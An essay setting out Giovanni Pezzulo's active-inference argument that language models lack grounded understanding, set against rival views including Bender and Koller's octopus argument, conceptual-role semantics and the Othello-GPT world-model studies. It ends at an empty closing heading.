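# Giovanni Pezzulo's case that language models lack grounded understanding, and the rival views

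## What it would mean for a language model to understand, and why earlier critics said it does not

Giovanni Pezzulo is a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council. He and his colleagues argue that meaning comes from acting in the world and predicting what will happen, and that large language models, which learn passively from text, lack this basis for understanding.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numerical weights, that first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists had argued for years about whether such models understand before Pezzulo joined the dispute, and they often meant different things by "understand". Pezzulo starts from active inference, a theory that perception, learning and action all reduce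 the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it senses. The earlier critics started from language and how these models learn it.

### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then receives the beginning of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "grapes" should get a very low probability and "deserved" a much higher one. A separate program, the optimizer, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next and changes the network's weights to make that token more probable.

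The optimizer works to lower a number called the loss. This is the negative log probability of each token given the tokens before it, added up over the text:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, a model that gave "deserved" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The formula uses no data other than tokens, so knowledge of professors and grades lowers the loss exactly to the extent that it improves the model's prediction. Both sides of the dispute build on this fact.

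Developers call this stage pre-training. Afterwards they train the model on dialogues and on examples of instructions being followed. They also pay people to pick the best of several responses, and use those choices to train the model to give answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming they add training by trial and error, in which the model produces many attempts, a checker marks the ones that work, and the optimizer makes those more likely. Many current models also learn from images. These additions complicate the debate because the best-known argument that language models don't understand concerns only pre-training.

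### Three things called understanding

A person who says that an LLM understands may mean that it uses language competently, by answering questions, paraphrasing and drawing the right inferences. They may instead mean that its words refer to things, so that "cup" in its output refers to cups. Or they may mean that it has an internal model of the world that guides action and represents things and how they change when someone handles them.

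These abilities can occur separately, as with the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", which Pezzulo's group discusses. A chatbot can explain that rough handling might break the cup, translate the request into Italian and recommend holding the cup by its base, all without a cup in reach. An image-recognition program can connect the word "cup" to the object by drawing a box around the right item whenever it receives the word, but it cannot paraphrase the request or predict what a hard squeeze would do. A monkey that has handled eggs expects a thin shell to break and loosens its grip, although it has no language.

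Downes (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarises a paper by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who divide understanding differently, into having concepts, representing the current state of the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They conclude that LLMs can do all three, though by running many mechanisms in parallel where a person would look for a single simple rule. All three kinds concern what the network represents internally, so Beckmann and Queloz could be right even if Pezzulo is also right that the models are not grounded in action.

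### The octopus and the argument from form

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the critics their standard argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents. Formally it is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to get across. To understand is to recover i from e. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
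2. The training of a language model supplies only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough signal for a learner to work out which intents go with them.

On this argument, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. The argument also covers conventional meaning, the meaning an expression keeps from one use to the next, because checking whether a sentence is true requires something other than sentences.

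They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and replies in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt turned out. O cannot build one because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it falls back on a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this reply, but only because A supplies its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks and A begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, but O fails to help.

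Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives usable advice. That counts against the octopus story as a forecast, but less than it seems to, because the octopus had only two people's chatter to learn from. An LLM learns from the writing of a great many people who know about bears, and a current chatbot has also had later training.

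They also cite studies suggesting that children need more than listening to learn a language, in answer to the common reply that listening is enough. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who played with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn a label when they and the speaker are attending to the same object. These studies are good evidence about children and come close to Pezzulo's theme, but they don't settle whether a machine with vastly more text could come to understand language in another way.

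### Objections to each premise

Philosophers have mostly challenged the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill place meaning in the relations of concepts to one another, their conceptual role, which text might well supply. Others agree that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires perceptual contact. People today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because a chain of speakers links them to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that an LLM's words may refer in the same way if the model belongs to the speech community. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the example of a photocopier. If a page of a biography blows into a broken copier, "Shakespeare" on the accidental copies still refers to Shakespeare. They argue that an LLM's output can inherit meaning similarly, even in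 sentences nobody has written before, because the model is causally sensitive to what makes its training text intelligible. But nobody thinks a photocopier understands Shakespeare, so this argument does more to separate reference from understanding than to show that LLMs understand.

The premise that training supplies only form fitted the systems of 2020, but it does not fit chatbots. Bender and Koller allowed that a learner could pick up some meaning from data that pairs text with something else. They said that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could never learn to execute a program, but conceded that such code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial grounding. Human feedback looks like a stronger case, since a rater's choice between two answers is evidence of what a person wanted from the words, which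 is close to the communicative intent they call i. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that chatbots can come to share human concepts because they rely on what people tell them. So the argument, as Bender and Koller framed it, applies to pre-training but not to most of the models people now use.

The remaining claim is that form carries too little signal. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply, because people keep having new things to say. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses the limits of memorisation to argue the opposite. An LLM can memorise only a small fraction of its training text, so it has to predict the rest some other way, and predicting it well requires semantics. Bender and Koller describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form, and say that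 nobody can reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also calls text a projection, in his case of the world, but concludes that a network that predicts text well learns a model of the world (quoted in Mitchell (2025), *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). How much the projection loses is an empirical question, and it is hard to see how an argument from principle could settle it.

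Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these systems ever became as accurate as those trained on matched pairs, that would seem to contradict their thesis. But they immediately added that accurate translation might not require understanding. That reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it every time a machine succeeds is no longer making a claim that performance could test.

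### Whether Mitchell is a grounding critic

Mitchell and her Santa Fe colleague David Krakauer surveyed the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022; published in a journal in 2023). Mitchell has doubts about LLMs, but the survey's main finding is more modest than the octopus argument. It describes two camps. One holds that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. The other holds that they cannot understand, because they have no experience of the world and no mental models of it; a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. In a 2022 poll that the survey cites, 51 per cent of 480 language-processing researchers said that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

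The survey explains why test scores had not settled the argument. BERT, a language model from Google, came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human understanding rests on causal mental models, and that the systems of 2022 lacked the abilities these models provide. But they call the existing methods of cognitive science "inadequate" to decide the matter for LLMs, and they accept that there could be a new, nonhuman form of understanding built on statistics at enormous scale.

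Mitchell's later work also suggests that she does not rule out in principle that text can yield meaning, because she changed her mind twice in response to evidence. In 2025 she reviewed the evidence that networks form world models, much of it from a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The first study did not persuade her. A second impressed her, and she and her collaborators tried to refute it and failed. Then a further analysis suggested that the network relied on a large collection of narrow rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs was still missing.

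Her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, is about testing. Her group gave simple pattern puzzles to people and to three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* still described the lack of adequate methods for measuring machine cognition as her central complaint.

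Mitchell comes nearest to Pezzulo in the *Jagged Intelligence* essay, where she explains why training on language alone will not suffice. She describes humans as "active seekers of information, not passive predictors of next tokens", with bodies, curiosity and a stake in what happens to them. Yet in an interview published in March 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, adding that a body certainly makes learning more efficient. The two statements are consistent if humans get good world models by acting in the world but there may be other ways to get them. She is best described as a critic of the evidence who has some sympathy with the grounding view.

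### Five positions, and a sixth

Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, sorts the parties by two questions. The first is whether an LLM has inferential semantics, a grasp of how pieces of text relate to one another. The second is whether it has referential semantics, a connection between words and things. Those who think it has referential semantics disagree about whether this comes from the model's internal structure or from its causal ties to human speakers.

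| Position | Relations among words | Reference | Held by, according to Søgaard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, through an internal world model | Søgaard's earlier papers |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Butlin |
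| 6 | Yes | Yes, by both routes | Søgaard now |

Søgaard suspects that people in the first row belong in the second. The 2020 paper partly supports him, since it grants that BERT had probably learned "something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. He also notes that Lederman and Mahowald are arguably agnostic about understanding, which is consistent with their photocopier analogy.

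He argues against the fifth position with a thought experiment. Suppose a pre-trained model is already so good at dialogue that feedback training changes none of its weights. The original model and the resulting chatbot are identical, yet on that position only the chatbot, its copies and their copies would understand. He finds this absurd. Butlin's side need not find it absurd, since a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. His objection to the fourth position is harder to dismiss. If causal contact with human text is enough for understanding, then a model that has learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops understands language too.

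Søgaard does not place Pezzulo or Mitchell in the table. Pezzulo is probably closest to the second row, since he can grant that LLMs capture relations among words while denying that these connect to anything the model has dealt with. Mitchell fits no row well, because she asks how good the internal model is. The table also has no column for action. For Søgaard, a world model is anything that amounts to a broad, interpretable graph of concepts, and he accepts that a database such as WordNet, a machine-readable thesaurus, could be one. For Pezzulo, a world model must include how the agent's own actions change the hidden state of its surroundings, so WordNet falls short because it links "cup" to other words but doesn't record how hard to grip one.

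## Pezzulo's argument that meaning comes from acting on the world

Pezzulo includes action in his definition of a world model because he thinks a brain's purpose is to keep a body alive, and that it models the world to the extent that this helps. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, expresses this idea mathematically. Pezzulo regularly co-writes papers with Friston.

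### How active inference works

An animal has to keep certain quantities within narrow limits. Human body temperature, for example, has to stay near 37°C. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) starts from this fact. Sensations that go with leaving those limits are improbable for a living animal of that kind. Active inference calls this improbability surprise, defined as −ln P(o), where o is an observation, so an animal stays alive by keeping surprise low.

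The animal needs a generative model to judge how probable an observation is. The model, P(o, s), links observations to the hidden states that cause them. An apple is a hidden state, and its image on the retina is an observation. The animal can use the model to predict the image from the apple, or to infer the apple from the image. Inference produces a set of probabilities, Q(s), which researchers call a belief even when it isn't conscious.

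Working out surprise exactly means summing over every possible cause, and there are usually far too many. The theory therefore substitutes a quantity that a brain could plausibly compute, the variational free energy. In the notation of Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, its simplest form is:

F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and E_Q is an average over the belief Q. The first term, complexity, is how far the animal's new belief is from its earlier one. The second, accuracy, is how well the new belief accounts for the observation. A good belief has high accuracy and low complexity.

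In an invented example, a cup is equally likely to be porcelain or plastic, and a tap makes porcelain ring 80 per cent of the time and plastic 20 per cent. You tap the cup and it rings. The overall probability of a ring was 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69. If you still think porcelain and plastic are equally likely, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and F is 0.92. If you raise the probability of porcelain to 80 per cent, complexity rises by 0.19, but accuracy improves by more than that, and F falls to 0.69. It can't go lower, because free energy is never less than surprise.

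From there, only a different observation could lower F, and you have to act to get one. An animal in the midday sun whose model predicts a temperature of 37°C has to find shade. Pezzulo and his co-authors illustrate this with a simulated agent that has a built-in expectation that its finger is horizontal, when the finger is actually vertical. If the agent can act, it moves the finger until it is horizontal. If it can't, its estimate settles halfway between the real angle and the preferred one, so the estimate is wrong and the expectation is still unmet.

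Planning requires another quantity. Free energy depends on observations, and nobody has observations from the future, as Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Five Fristonian Formulae*. So the agent scores each policy π, a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives a version that, in simpler notation, reads:

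G(π) = −E[D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P(o | C)]

The averages are over the observations the agent would expect if it followed the policy. The first term is information gain, the amount by which those observations would change the agent's beliefs. The second measures how well the observations would match its preferences, C. Because of the minus signs, the best policy has the lowest G.

Parr and Pezzulo simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, the agent doesn't know which, and it cannot leave either arm once it has entered. The remaining arm holds a cue that shows where the reward is. The agent goes to the cue first because doing so resolves its uncertainty between two equally likely locations (an information gain of 0.69), and then it collects the reward. The formula already favors actions that gain information, so the agent has no separate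 drive for curiosity. It has no separate notion of reward either. A simulated mouse "wants" cheese in the sense that its model gives a high probability to finding cheese, and it acts to make that prediction come true.

### Predicting a consequence and predicting a word

In their 2023 paper Pezzulo and colleagues count GPT among generative models, so they don't object to prediction as such. They object to what the model predicts and where its data come from. An agent's world model contains a term of this kind:

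P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next hidden state given the present one and the agent's action a. A language model in pre-training learns P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which has no separate term for an action. Tokens can describe actions, and a model that has read "she squeezed the glass" many times will learn what tends to come next. But other people chose to squeeze the glass and to write about it, and the model's predictions don't change the next sentence in its training data.

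### The argument in steps

*Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) and *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) together make roughly the following argument.

1. Organisms learn by controlling what they sense. Even seeing usually begins with an eye movement.
2. By intervening, a learner can test a model of causes in ways that observation alone does not allow.
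3. Bodily needs make some outcomes good and others bad for the organism, so its model of the world includes what matters to it.
4. Humans attach language to knowledge they have already gained in this way. Infants exchange looks and take turns before they talk.
5. Developers of current AI reverse the order. They train a model on language that other people produced, and add vision, movement and goals later, if at all.
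6. So the words of such a model lack the grounding that human words have.

An obvious objection to the first step is that people learn a great deal by sitting still and listening. The 2025 paper answers that a child watching a teacher still learns in a social situation and with its own goals. That is true, but it uses "active" in a broader sense than handling objects.

The claim about intervention is the easiest to make precise, here with another invented example. Staff in a kitchen grip 100 fragile cups gently and 100 sturdy cups hard, and 5 cups break in each group. Nobody can tell from this record whether a hard grip breaks fragile cups, because nobody gripped a fragile cup hard. Perhaps grip makes no difference and any cup has a 5 per cent chance of breaking, or perhaps a hard grip breaks fragile cups 90 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses fit the record equally well, and another ten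 thousand cups handled in the same way would not separate them. Gripping just three fragile cups hard could distinguish them, because the chance that all three break is 1 in 8,000 under the first hypothesis and 73 per cent under the second.

Parr and Pezzulo describe the difference using the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation. In the record, P(break | hard grip) is 0.05, because the staff gripped hard only when the cup was sturdy. P(break | do(hard grip)) is the chance that a cup breaks when someone picks one of the 200 at random and grips it hard. If hard grips break fragile cups 90 per cent of the time, that chance is about 0.48.

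The formula for expected free energy also shows which action would be more informative. For an agent undecided between the two hypotheses, one firm grip on a fragile cup has an expected information gain of 0.43, while another gentle grip has a gain of zero. The preference term favors the gentle grip, because the agent prefers not to break the cup.

But this example is not enough to support Pezzulo's argument. The kitchen record is uninformative because nobody ran the experiment. A learner could get the answer just as well by reading a report from someone who had, and human writing is full of such reports. A passive learner can't choose which experiment to run, which matters when nobody has yet written down the one it needs. This is a real handicap for making discoveries, but it hardly hinders learning what "fragile" means.

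### Evidence from navigation and bodily regulation

Pezzulo and colleagues in 2026 review five groups of brain circuits to support the claim that language rests on older models. Navigation is the best developed case. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells fire when the animal is at a particular spot. In the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, grid cells fire at many spots arranged in a hexagonal lattice. As the rat moves, the system uses the movement to update its estimate of position. Grid-cell activity and spontaneous sequences in the hippocampus can appear before the animal has navigated anywhere. Pezzulo's group infers that the map comes largely preconfigured, and that the animal then aligns it with the world by moving about.

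The same circuits also seem to handle things other than places. In one experiment in their review, rats pressed a lever to start a tone that changed in pitch and had to release the lever at a target frequency. Cells of the kind that mark locations on the floor also marked particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. When they later drew conclusions about the characters, brain scans showed a grid-like pattern in the entorhinal cortex, as if they were moving across a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other.

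This is good evidence that brains reuse the mechanisms of navigation for abstract matters. It is weaker evidence about language, because a position on a popularity scale is not yet the meaning of a word. And if the map exists before the animal has explored anything, the animal's own actions did not create it. Pezzulo's group can reply that evolution created it through the actions of ancestors, and the 2025 paper treats evolution as the slowest timescale on which organisms learn from the world. A critic could then ask why training on records of human action shouldn't count as a similar inheritance.

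Bodily regulation supports the claim that outcomes matter to organisms. The brain cannot directly observe a need for food or warmth, so it infers the need from internal signals and acts ahead of time to prevent a shortage, which physiologists call allostasis. These actions range from sweating to buying an umbrella. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, this regulation gives an organism its own standard of success from the start, whereas engineers usually have to give an AI system a reward. They suggest, more tentatively, that emotions and a lasting sense of self may develop from the same inferences.

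This helps to explain why someone who hears "be careful, it is fragile" takes care. It is less clear whether it also explains what "fragile" means, since a reader understands the word in a story about a stranger's vase.

### Three things the thesis could mean

The claim that meaning comes from acting could be read in three ways. It could mean that action is part of what meaning is. It could mean that nobody acquires meaning without acting, though a person who has it could keep it while paralysed. Or it could mean that learners who act end up with better models than learners who don't.

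Pezzulo and colleagues come closest to a claim about what meaning is in a passage of the 2023 paper on the concept of a jumping frog. The concept is a hidden state that predicts many things at once, including something green that leaps, a croak, the usual stories about frogs, and what you would feel if you touched one. "Action is part and parcel of this concept," they write. But they count moving the eyes towards the frog as an action, and a person could learn the stories by reading. The passage describes what a concept contains in a model of this design, but it does not show that every concept must include action.

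The claim about learning is much better supported, at least for humans and other animals. According to the 2026 paper, concepts "emerge through interaction before being labeled with words". In *Active inference goes to school*, Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024) describe supporting evidence from an experiment with three-month-old infants, who cannot grasp objects well and do not understand other people's goal-directed actions. Experimenters gave some of the infants Velcro mittens that made toys stick to their hands. After handling toys with the mittens, these infants recognised the same action when an experimenter in similar mittens performed it. However, the experiment concerns understanding actions rather than words, and Di Paolo and colleagues decline to say that a system without a body could never understand.

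According to the 2025 paper, agents who choose their own inputs and goals build "richer and more adaptive predictive models". This claim compares their performance with that of agents who don't, so an experiment with machines could show it to be false.

Pezzulo's texts support the claim about learning as an account of organisms, and offer the claim about performance as a conjecture about machines. They do not establish that action is part of meaning, and the last step of his argument needs either that or a proof that machines must learn as animals do. The argument also risks being true only by definition. The 2026 paper uses "grounded" for knowledge that comes from lived interaction with an environment, so a model trained only on text is ungrounded whatever experiments show. How much this limits the model remains open.

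### Understanding as explaining one's own choices

In 2021 Parr and Pezzulo had used a different test. They defined machine understanding as a machine's ability to explain its own actions when asked, which requires it to infer why it acted and then communicate the answer. When asked about its first move, their maze agent replied that it had not known where the reward was, so it had explored by going to the cue. When asked about its second, it replied that it had known where the reward was and had gone to get it. Parr and Pezzulo concluded that this met their criteria for a simple form of understanding.

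Parr and Pezzulo then questioned an agent that had never entered the maze. It first gave an incoherent explanation, saying that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight there. After "hearing" this answer, the agent revised its beliefs, and its second explanation was a coherent but false story in which it had guessed wrong. Parr and Pezzulo hold that all insight into one's own behaviour is confabulation of this kind, constrained to varying degrees by evidence.

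This test is less demanding in one way than the standard in the later papers. The agent had no body, and its designers wrote the maze, the vocabulary and the grammar into its model, so it did not learn the meaning of "reward" or "cue" by acting. They still credited it with understanding. The test is more demanding in another way, because a fluent explanation counts only if it derives from what the agent did and believed. A chatbot can explain its answers, but to apply the 2021 test to it, a researcher would have to find out whether the explanation follows from the process that produced the answer.

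### Control instead of communicative intent

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text lacks a link to communicative intent. In their 2026 discussion of the fragile cup, Pezzulo and colleagues list the speaker's intention among the things a world model supplies, along with where the cup is, whether the listener can reach it, how to lift it without breaking it, and what would follow if it broke. On this view, an intention is another hidden state of the world, which a listener infers much as they infer the cup's weight.

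The two objections call for different solutions. A camera on the island would give Bender and Koller's octopus some of what they say it needs, because it could then match words with things. Pezzulo would still want the octopus to act on those things itself, for example by throwing a coconut. Similarly, pairing text with pictures or video partly answers Bender and Koller's objection, but leaves Pezzulo's largely unanswered as long as other people choose the pictures.

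### Whether active inference explains meaning

Some philosophers and scientists who share Pezzulo's interest in bodies and action doubt that active inference can explain meaning as he claims. Many of them belong to the enactive school, which holds that meaning arises from an organism's effort to maintain itself. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) try to reconcile the two camps and acknowledge the difficulties. They use "meaning" to refer to relevance, or how an agent picks out what matters in a situation without searching through everything it knows.

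One difficulty is that the mathematics applies too widely. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam fall into step, and a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion and so minimising free energy, but nobody thinks the swinging means anything to a pendulum. Kiverstein and colleagues reply by distinguishing "mere" active inference, which covers pendulums, from "adaptive" active inference, in which an agent compares possible actions by their expected free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium that alternates between swimming straight ahead and tumbling to find a new direction. It tumbles while it can learn something by doing so, and swims when it expects to reach food.

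The distinction deals with the case of pendulums but leaves the problem of relevance unsolved. An agent needs a list of policies before it can compare them, and Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the designer supplies this list in most active inference models. The maze agent never has to work out whether the colour of the walls matters, because its model contains no walls. The modeller also supplies C, the preferences that represent what matters to the agent. Kiverstein and colleagues propose that an agent with a history of self-sustaining habits would seldom face an open-ended list, since its habits would already have made some features of a situation stand out. They take this idea from enactive theory and conclude that the free energy framework needs that theory to solve the problem of meaning, which is a considerable concession for a defence of active inference.

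Kiverstein and colleagues also answer two objections to the mathematics. In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer find deep tensions between the free energy principle and enactive theory. They argue, among other things, that a system which keeps returning to the same set of states retains no trace of its history, whereas living things develop and change permanently. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues showed that, in a class of simple systems, the equations hold only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, although an agent is supposed to regulate the exchange. Kiverstein and colleagues reply to both objections that the equations are idealisations, which real systems can violate for a time while conforming to them on average. They add that an agent that explores has to keep reorganising itself and so carries its history along.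 They admit that nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

In 2019, Shigeru Taguchi and Tom Froese, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had also argued that a simulated agent only behaves as if it had concerns, because its existence does not depend on what it does. The 2022 paper leaves open whether they are right. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a newer active inference account of relevance along with the earlier attempts, and finds that none of them adequately explains it. It adds that every other framework in cognitive science has also failed to explain relevance. Pezzulo could accept that verdict and keep most of his argument, because his claims about how animals learn rest on biology and not on the formulas. But he would have to give up the suggestion that an agent has meaning simply because it minimises expected free energy.

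## Whether text alone can give meaning or a model of the world

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists think text can provide more than Pezzulo allows. Some argue that meaning or reference does not require contact with the things words refer to. Others train neural networks on sequences of symbols alone, then examine the networks' internals for a model of whatever produced the sequences.

### Meaning as conceptual role

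In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue against the assumption, which they find in Bender and Koller, that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. Many meaningful words, such as "justice" and "wit", don't refer to objects. Anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion", although none exists, and "perpetual motion machine", although none could. A critic can answer that aphids and accordions do exist and that the phrase merely combines them, but it is harder to answer this way for "justice".

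They use the postage stamp to show what fixes meaning instead. A country could make its stamps of glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house. You have probably never considered these possibilities, but you would accept each as a stamp because you know roughly that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people understood at once that they could buy stamps with them. The concept's relations to payment, letters and delivery together make up its conceptual role. The equation f = m·a similarly relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and people use it without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

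If role fixes meaning, then meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell what a system means from its architecture, training data or training objective. If they are right, Pezzulo cannot take the last step of his argument, which infers what a model's words lack from how the model learned. But Piantadosi and Hill then need evidence that LLMs have the right relations. They cite the models' success at tasks that depend on such relations, and they explain why a model could learn these relations from text. People use their concepts to produce text, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from it, much as an astronomer can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

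How much of a concept's role text can supply depends on what that role includes. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe it as the part a concept plays in a person's reasoning or in guiding her actions. If guiding action counts, the role of "cup" includes how someone reaches for one, and a model without hands lacks that part. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this. They treat reference as one optional part of a role and allow that experience of agency may lead to the most human-like understanding, but they think such additions enrich an existing meaning, as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the existing concept of water. Their view is compatible with Pezzulo's claim that learners who act get better models, but it conflicts with the claim that action is part of meaning itself, unless meaning comes in degrees.

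### What a network learned from lists of Othello moves

Researchers can test whether a network can recover hidden structure from symbols. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and these then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current position, which the list of earlier moves does not show directly.

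Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, and each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can move. The network received no rules, no board and no information about which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

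They then tested whether the network represents the board internally. They trained a probe, a small separate network that takes Othello-GPT's internal activity as input and classifies each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so they also altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

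Simple linear probes, which can only add up weighted signals, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, so the more powerful probe may have been computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network encoded discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe could read the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

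These results bear mainly on the claim that nobody acquires meaning without acting, and they count against it as far as world models are concerned. Othello-GPT comes close to meeting Pezzulo's definition of a world model. Each token is an action, and the network learned how actions change a hidden state, yet it chose none of the moves it learned from. Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules are exact and the record of a game is complete, whereas most writing about cups omits nearly everything about how people hold them.

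Such models can also be fragile. When Li and colleagues trained the network on championship games instead, its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. Expert games may reveal less about the rules, because experts avoid many legal moves, but the network also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a clearer failure in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), when they trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a possible turn, but the street maps implied by their routes included streets that do not exist, and the networks could fail when they had to take a detour. This fits Pezzulo's conjecture that passive learners form poorer models, but does not test it, because no network in the study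 learned by driving.

### What relations leave open

Othello also illustrates the main objection to conceptual role, which is that relations among symbols do not determine what the symbols are about. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having a model of the game, but the link between model and game includes a convention that assigns each token to a particular square, and the training data do not contain that convention. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the opening position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. A learner given a complete list of legal games therefore could not tell which of two opposite corners the token "A1" names.

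In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) generalize the objection. An LLM represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and relating vectors to one another never connects them to the world. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit. Hattangadi and Schoubye reject that exception. An electronic AND gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, which matches the logical rule for "and", but that pattern could belong to an electrical panel as easily as to a thought. If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or".

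Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is only one part of meaning, so symbols can have meaning even if their reference isn't fixed. They can also say that relations nearly fix reference, leaving little for contact with the world to add. In Othello, pointing to the physical square that "C5" names is enough to rule out the half-turn. Patel and Pavlick found something similar with colour. Given a few examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, language models could map other colour words to the right region. A strict critic will note that a colour code is still a string of symbols, but the result suggests that a learner could get the structure from text first and the contact afterwards, the reverse of the order that Pezzulo finds in infants.

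### From text to things

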